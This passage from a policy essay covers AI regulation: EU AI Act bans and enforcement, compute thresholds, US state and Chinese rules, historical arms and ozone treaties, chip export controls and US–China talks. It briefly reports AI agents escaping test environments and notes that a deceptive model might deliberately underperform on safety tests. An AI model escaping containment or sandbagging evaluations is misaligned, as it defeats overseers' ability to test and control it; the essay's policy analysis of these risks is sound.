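The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately, inferring emotions at work or school in most cases, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion. Police can use live facial recognition in public only in narrow circumstances.

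Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Wang and colleagues had used such images as their example of a well-documented harm that could justify a technology-specific rule.

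The wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, treats companies and users differently. A company breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make this material. It also breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose.

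The ban specifies the harm but lets companies choose how to prevent it. They can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its output or combine several methods. Their safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of prohibited images, but developers don't have to remove the underlying ability to generate images. Because companies can choose their methods, the rule should withstand changes in technology better than a required filter would, but officials will have to decide what counts as reasonable. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

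A compute threshold would be almost useless against this harm. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their maximum speed, that is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/200 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The penalties also differ. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were handling "nudification" apps. This is a sensible way to extend the ban's reach, because a small developer may be anonymous or based abroad but still need an app store to reach customers.

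### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In some requests, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed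 summary of their training data, which is a duty for general-purpose models both above and below the 10^25 threshold.

In early November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She said requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible.

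It is unclear how far the Act covers models before their release. Some legal experts say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even on the official's reading, a company could use a very capable model for its own research without triggering these duties, as long as nothing escaped. The AI Office is following the issue, and briefed the Act's advisory forum on automated AI research in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

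The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Requirements such as "accuracy" and "human oversight" apply to many technologies, but companies need detailed standards to know what these requirements mean in practice. By contrast, a company can tell whether a model's training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP without waiting for a standards body, although it still needs guidance on what to do next.

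### Did departing from neutrality help?

Ojanen concluded in 2025 that the Act has a better scope and is more durable because of its departures from technology neutrality, the principle of regulating effects rather than particular technologies. He reasoned that a durable AI law needs to cover new kinds of system, anticipate new risks and have institutions that can update it.

The special provisions for general-purpose models mainly help with the first. On the second, he found the use-based rules weak. They require companies to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks and rely heavily on monitoring after release, so they may miss unexpected abilities. The list of high-risk uses is also fairly rigid, because the Commission can add new uses only within areas already on it. He was more positive on the third, since the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, but he thought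 that doing so without a parliamentary debate was undemocratic.

The study could not test this conclusion in practice because there was no version of the Act without a compute threshold to compare it with, and the Commission could not yet enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Ojanen describes the Act's durability as only potential and warns that a political climate favouring deregulation could undermine it.

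Events in 2026 give his conclusion mixed support. Legislators added the two image bans about eight months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so at least some targeted rules can change fairly quickly. They had to amend the Act to do so, which gave elected representatives a say. But the same amendment delayed the high-risk rules, and the compute threshold has not changed since 2024. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP when the Act became law.

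### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, combines a compute test with a revenue test. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

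The law uses a compute test to determine which companies must look for catastrophic risks, and it defines those risks by naming particular dangers. These include help with biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control, where the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsors first proposed a test based on the cost of training, but the final version largely follows California's approach.

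| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

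A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but only $1 million for a single violation in California. However, California's law clearly covers developers' internal use of their models, since it requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. Whether the EU law covers internal use is disputed.

The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the model would fall outside both state laws. California officials can't designate such a model, but they review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

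Both states have also adopted targeted rules. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. Both laws apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

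### China's rules for human-like AI

China has mostly regulated AI one application at a time. It adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, then for deepfakes, and then for public generative AI services. Its rules for human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, continue this approach.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. A service would have to remind users that they were talking to AI and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions, and services could not imitate an elderly user's relatives.

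The draft also would have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. User counts are a better measure than FLOP for the risk of emotional dependence, because a small model with a million lonely users can do more harm than a large model with no users. They are a poor measure for catastrophic risks, which a model could pose before it has any customers.

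### How many models the thresholds cover

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used past trends in training compute and in how developers divide it among models to forecast how the numbers would grow. They gave 90 percent intervals for the first two rows below.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
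| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The number of newly covered models rises every year under the two absolute thresholds but stays nearly constant under the relative threshold, because that threshold rises with the largest training run. The forecast depends on those trends continuing, so a pause or a change in how companies use compute could make it wrong.

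A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run, would keep a regulator's workload manageable. Training GPT-6 Astra took somewhat more than 10^27 FLOP, based on Fithian's estimate of the chips OpenAI needed and the chip speed in MIRI's draft. A threshold at a tenth of this would be more than ten times higher than the EU's. But a model could fall below a relative threshold because a competitor trained a larger one, without becoming any safer. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

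This makes it hard to say which way the EU should move its threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to supervise only the most advanced models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. A single threshold can't do both, which is a good reason to keep the power to designate individual models.

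### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the Act's costs cover its high-risk rules. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

The Center for Data Innovation gave a much higher estimate: a small business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000. Most of this was for setting up a quality management system from scratch. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that many companies already have one. The estimates vary widely because the cost depends on what a company was doing before the law. All of them predate the final text and the rules for general-purpose models.

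The Omnibus is better evidence that the costs exceeded expectations. Its preamble attributes the extra burden to delays in preparing standards and national authorities. The Omnibus therefore simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where other product laws give the same protection. Machinery now falls mainly under its own safety law. These changes reduce the cost of overlapping rules, and they need not reduce coverage if officials are right that the protection is equivalent.

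For large models, the cost of training gives some idea of who can afford to comply. At the chip speed in MIRI's draft, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, that costs $5.6 million, and reaching the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP costs $56 million. If evaluations, security and reporting cost a developer $2 million, they would add 36 percent to the computing bill at the EU's threshold, but less than 4 percent at the American ones.

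The fixed costs of compliance could therefore be a fairly heavy burden for a company that has only just crossed the EU's compute threshold. A revenue test helps small companies, but it exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold very little. Such a company could train a model as dangerous as an established competitor's.

### Harmful systems below the threshold

Critics argue that compute thresholds direct attention to the wrong models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a less strict successor, SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

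*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute doesn't track every risk and treats a threshold as a first filter before closer scrutiny. It defends the filter because developers can estimate compute before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. It also gives an example of the unexpected abilities that Ojanen cited in defence of the threshold. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A rule that names known dangers can't easily cover abilities that nobody expected. However, some researchers think such jumps result partly from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

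The usual reply to Newsom's objection is that other rules cover small systems. This is largely true where the harm comes from a known use. A nudification app, a biased hiring tool and a manipulative companion chatbot can all run on small models, and at least one of the laws above covers each of them. In these cases, a lower compute threshold would cover many more harmless models while adding little protection.

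The reply is much weaker for small models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The revoked American executive order had a lower threshold for biological models, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has one. The EU could designate a general-purpose model, but a model that does only biology may not qualify as one. If a developer openly releases a general-purpose model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission hasn't designated it, the Act's model rules require only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, not a test of whether the model can design a pathogen.

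## What earlier treaties show about substitution and participation

A domestic law applies to every company that operates in a country, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Those states can also shift their effort to something the treaty leaves out. Governments have dealt with both problems in agreements on warships, nuclear tests and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Battleships and cruisers

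After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. The Washington Naval Treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), committed them, along with France and Italy, to stop. The treaty limited the size of individual warships, but it limited each navy's total tonnage only for battleships and aircraft carriers.

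| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | Total tonnage allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | US and Britain 525,000 each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two), 8-inch guns | US and Britain 135,000 each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each |
| Other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | No limit |

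The battleship limits worked for more than a decade. Apart from two British ships that the treaty allowed, the three largest navies began no new battleships until 1937. They started competing in cruisers instead. Most recent cruisers had been smaller, with 6-inch guns, but navies now treated the treaty's upper limit for cruisers as a target. The first American "treaty cruisers" carried ten 8-inch guns on about 9,100 tons, which left little weight for armour.

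A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer large ones, and France and Italy stayed away. In 1930 the London treaty set totals for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches: 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. It also set totals for these three navies' destroyers, submarines and cruisers with smaller guns. France and Italy refused to accept these limits.

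The London agreement, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also closed a gap for small aircraft carriers. The 1922 Washington treaty had not counted carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan had begun building one. But the new treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built heavily armed torpedo boats below that limit, one of which capsized in a storm in 1934. Japan also built cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest caliber that the limits on smaller cruisers allowed, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. It had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the main limits expired at the end of 1936.

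A compute ceiling on each AI training run, with no cap on total compute, resembles the 1922 rule on cruisers. Developers could respond with many runs just below the ceiling, but these may be a poor substitute for one large run, as ten cruisers are for a battleship. The naval treaties still saved their members a great deal of money on the most expensive ships.

The 1922 treaty also restricted how members could help arm countries that hadn't joined. Shipyards in member states could not build those countries a warship that broke the size limits, and members could not sell or give their own warships to a foreign navy. A compute treaty would need a similar rule to stop data centres in member states from carrying out banned training runs for non-members.

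The comparison is weakest on verification. The naval treaties had no inspections, and Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons each. But warships took years to build, and rivals could photograph them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in three hours, and the violation would not be visible from outside.

### Nuclear tests

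In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to find out might also spy. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on national security, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

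The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal, so the signatories moved their testing underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests worldwide took place there. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow weapons development. France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

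In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. They had to estimate that power from seismic waves, using a relationship of roughly this form:

seismic magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of a depends on the rock. It was about 0.35 higher at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, because seismic waves travelled better there. Applying the Nevada value to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would appear to be about 290 kilotons. Disagreement over this correction contributed to American accusations in the 1980s that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the limit.

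In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which settled much of the dispute. A new protocol then allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The two countries had also signed a companion treaty in 1976 that applied the 150-kiloton limit to explosions for civil engineering, since otherwise either side could have described a weapons test as construction.

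A FLOP limit has a similar problem, because the capability that a given number of FLOP produces depends on training methods. But these methods keep changing, whereas geologists could measure the rock once.

The stakes of an undetected violation may differ even more. In 1974 both countries already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a hidden test slightly over the limit would hardly have changed the balance between them. War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements relied on this kind of parity. If one hidden training run could give a country a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, its rivals would have much less reason to tolerate uncertainty about compliance.

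### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a targeted agreement that included a small general cap. It listed five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Governments agreed to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This limit applied to the CFCs as a group, so companies could choose which ones to cut first. The protocol weighted each chemical by the damage it did to ozone, so a ton of CFC-115, for instance, counted as 0.6 tons.

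The treaty didn't limit chemicals outside its list. Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which damage ozone less, and governments added those to the treaty in 1992. Another common replacement was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but warm the climate. HFC-134a, used in car air conditioning, traps about 1,400 times as much heat per ton as carbon dioxide over a century. The CFC it replaced traps about 11,000 times as much, so the substitution reduced the warming from each ton. The problem was that HFC use kept growing.

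Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment in 2016, 29 years after the original agreement. The amendment covers 18 HFCs and weights each by its effect on the climate. Most countries must cut their use by 80 to 85 percent by the 2030s or 2040s, depending on their income and circumstances. A member of the protocol isn't bound by the amendment until it ratifies it, so when a substance is added to the list, each country must decide again whether to take part. More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment.

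The original treaty attracted members partly by restricting trade. From 1990, members could not import the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay their additional costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did within about two years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

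These incentives built on the support of rich countries that already wanted to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined, or about $3.6 trillion under the protocol. No comparable estimate exists for an AI limit, and a country that stopped AI development alone might lose its lead without becoming much safer.

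Companies soon had other chemicals that could replace CFCs, but a government that wants the most powerful AI system has no equally useful and harmless substitute. Air samples can also reveal violations of the ozone treaty, whereas an illegal training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of the banned CFC-11 had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

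### When technology agreements attract members

Economists study participation by asking whether a country would gain by leaving. Suppose 100 identical countries can each install a safeguard that costs 3.5 and is worth 1 to every country. No country would install one alone, because it would spend 3.5 to gain 1. But if four countries act together, each gains 4 for the 3.5 it spends. If one of them then left, the other three would gain only 3 each and would stop installing safeguards, so the country that left would be worse off.

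With five members, each has a net gain of 1.5, but a member that leaves would gain 4 from the other four safeguards without contributing its own. The agreement therefore stops at four members, and the other 96 countries benefit without contributing. In general, the stable number of members in this model is the smallest whole number at least as large as the cost divided by the benefit.

In 2006, Scott Barrett found that treaties to develop and adopt breakthrough climate technologies generally couldn't escape this problem, because a country would still pay more to adopt the technology than it would itself gain. The exception was a technology with increasing returns, which becomes cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it. If the cost in the example fell by 0.05 for each other country with the safeguard, a country would gain by installing it once more than 50 others had. The treaty would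 only have to get that many countries to install it, and the rest would follow. The tanker standards under MARPOL spread in much the same way as more ports enforced them.

Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw showed in 2010 that increasing returns aren't always necessary. Barrett had treated the cost of adoption as fixed, but countries can reduce it through research. If research lowered the cost of the safeguard from 3.5 to 0.9, each of the 100 countries would install it for its own benefit. Each would then gain 99.1 before research costs, so even a small group might find a large research budget worthwhile.

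A technology agreement can still be a poor replacement for a general limit. *International Cooperation on Climate-Friendly Technologies* finds that an agreement on research alone leads to higher emissions, more research spending, or both, compared with the best possible outcome.

In a 2019 paper, Bård Harstad, Francesco Lancia and Alessia Russo studied compliance instead of membership. They modelled countries that repeatedly choose how much to pollute and which technologies to buy. In their model, countries tempted to cheat should invest more than usual in clean technology and less in technology that makes pollution more profitable, because this reduces the gain from cheating later. In AI, a large stock of training chips probably increases the temptation to break a compute limit, while inference-only chips probably reduce it.

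Adding technology rules can also reduce participation. In a 2016 model by Marco Battaglini and Harstad, a treaty that covered both emissions and technology investment attracted few members, while one limited to emissions could attract many more. Under an emissions-only treaty, countries invest too little if they expect to renegotiate soon, because the country with the best technology will be asked to make the largest cuts. A long treaty removes this worry, but only a large coalition finds one worthwhile. Each member therefore has a reason to stay, because its departure can cause the others to choose a shorter and worse agreement.

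Hoel and de Zeeuw's argument applies fairly well to joint research on cheap safeguards or inspection equipment. It applies poorly to a ban on capabilities research, because each country gives up something valuable and research on the ban won't remove that loss. Whether such a ban becomes more attractive as more countries join probably depends on why they are racing. Once its rivals stop, a government that fears being second has less reason to continue, while one that hopes to dominate has more.

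### Chip access as an incentive

A group of chip-producing countries could copy the ozone treaty's trade measures by selling advanced chips only to states that accept a compute limit. The concentrated supply chain makes this easier to organise than most trade restrictions. The arrangement would also give members a practical benefit that outsiders couldn't get without accepting the limit.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to such a system. It would have given close allies nearly unlimited access to AI chips and most other countries a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with more for governments and companies that met security conditions. It did not require recipients to limit their own AI development. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

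The replacement mainly tries to keep computing power from China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit on remote access equals about 750 H100s. At the chip speed in MIRI's draft, that many chips would take about 16 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

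These rules show the United States can attach conditions to chips even after they leave the country. For Malaysia or Brazil, which can't make advanced chips, reliable access could be a strong reason to accept inspections. China is a harder case. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the forecast is right, legal access would be valuable to China, but about 60 percent of its computing would come from elsewhere.

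China's interest in American chips may also be declining. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. The longer the United States withholds its chips, the more reason China has to replace them, which will make a later offer of access less valuable.

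China could also retaliate, which most countries outside the ozone treaty couldn't do effectively. It produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, which goes into chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended a suspension of its export curbs on gallium and other minerals, but The Straits Times quotes Chinese researchers as saying Beijing could still respond if American controls went further.

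The ozone treaty's fund paid for equipment that reduced the use of banned chemicals, whereas chips given as a reward for joining an AI treaty would increase the recipient's ability to break it. Inference-only chips would be safer, as would rented computing in an inspected data centre whose owner could cut off access. But a state that worries about being cut off will value rented computing less than its own chips.

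### Better verification can discourage joining

States may not welcome every improvement in inspection, because inspectors also learn things they were not looking for. War on the Rocks draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Missile silos are relatively easy to check from outside, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to go inside and may see unrelated commercial secrets.

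AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips can serve customers and train military systems. Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis would therefore help spies as well as inspectors trying to detect violations.

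Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a country if its rival complies, and this value falls in proportion to the chance that inspections miss a violation. Inspections that catch half of violations and expose secrets worth 1 leave a net benefit of 4. Inspections that catch 90 percent but expose secrets worth 6 leave only 3. The country would prefer the weaker inspections, and might refuse to join if the agreement required the stronger ones.

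A possible answer is equipment that reports only whether a data centre complied and lets its owner check exactly what information leaves the building. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture that such equipment could work against a hostile state. The nuclear treaties offer some encouragement, since the superpowers that couldn't agree on a few inspections in 1963 allowed measurements at their test sites 25 years later. But their political relationship had improved along with their instruments, so it is hard to know how much of the change better technology could have achieved alone.

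The leader in a technology also has less reason than its rivals to join a treaty. War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs without limiting them. Both might accept this if they feared a surprise more than they valued secrecy. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would not want to give its rival any warning.

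### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). They held the first session during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua reported that the next round would take place in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

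The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and the victim had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Its value will depend on details such as what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end, which an investor asks about in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of their contents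 or of when the two countries would negotiate them. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue.

Trump's and Xi's public positions leave room for narrow agreements but not much for a general compute limit. Trump told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi said that AI should always remain under human control (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. An analyst told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, partly because Beijing no longer knew whom to negotiate with in Washington.

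So far, the two governments have mainly agreed to exchange information and to restrict one military use, neither of which requires them to give up much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A communication channel can come before a more demanding agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the first test ban, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the United States and China have not announced any talks on limiting compute.

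## Design choices that lower the cost of targeted rules

The United States and China have so far accepted only AI rules that require little of them, and governments in general are probably more willing to adopt a targeted rule if it is less burdensome. Drafters can reduce the burden by changing what brings the rule into effect, how it describes the forbidden activity, whom it binds and when it expires. Almost every change that reduces the burden also increases the risk of missing something dangerous.

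### Filter by compute, then test

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of work, and most models have no such abilities. Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler therefore want regulators to use training compute mainly as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needed. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, proposes the same two stages and argues that testing every new model instead would put many startups out of business.

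In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of which are dangerous. The compute filter selects 55 models, 15 of them dangerous. The test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models it examines and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| Policy | Tests | Dangerous models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 98 |
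| Restrict everything above the filter | 0 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Filter, then test | 55 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Compared with testing every model, the filter saves 945 tests but lets through four additional dangerous models. If a test costs $200,000, testing every model would cost an extra $189 million, or about $47 million for each additional dangerous model stopped. It would also restrict 94 additional harmless models.

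The second stage has a drawback too, because its tests miss three dangerous models. If the government skipped the tests and restricted all 55 models, it would stop those three but also restrict 36 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, that is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does more than 12 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Someone who fears human extinction would readily accept restricting all 55, while someone mainly worried about fraud might not.

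A perfect test would catch three of the eight dangerous models that the two-stage system misses. The other five fall below the compute filter, so nobody tests them. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold with a margin of about a factor of ten, because developers may find better ways to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute filter suits specialised biological models at all. These models need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

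Capable general-purpose models can also fall below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer suggests also covering models that are as capable as those above the threshold, and admits that this is a fudge. Regulators would have to test some smaller models to find them, which would cancel part of the saving from using a threshold.

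The tests are unreliable, as Wang and colleagues argued. A company might also choose easy tests, or a deceptive model might deliberately do badly. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions above the threshold from the start, such as protecting the model against theft. The company would have to be able to drop these precautions if the model proved safe.

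With a compute filter, developers can't avoid the duty to test by failing to look for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would discourage companies from looking for those properties. The two-stage system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company whose model passes a weak test still escapes the restrictions, though outside evaluators would help prevent this.

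Regulators already use two-stage systems in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the risk in detail only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. These examples show that officials can run such a system, but they don't show that a compute filter and today's tests would find the dangerous AI models.

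### Define the function or the outcome

Rules that name a harm instead of a technique, such as the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, need less redrafting and let companies choose the cheapest way to comply.

A rule that targets dangerous abilities could save governments from having to decide when to lift a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a ban on systems that can copy themselves, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or do a large fraction of today's intellectual work. States might never need to relax such a ban, because it would be tied directly to the danger. Finke still prefers a compute limit for now, because nobody has defined these abilities well enough to withstand a determined attempt to get around the definition.

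A functional definition can also be far too broad. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to assess AI systems whose decisions had a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill also covered small choices made on the way to a final decision. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected this reading, but cautious employers would have had to pay for legal advice in the meantime.

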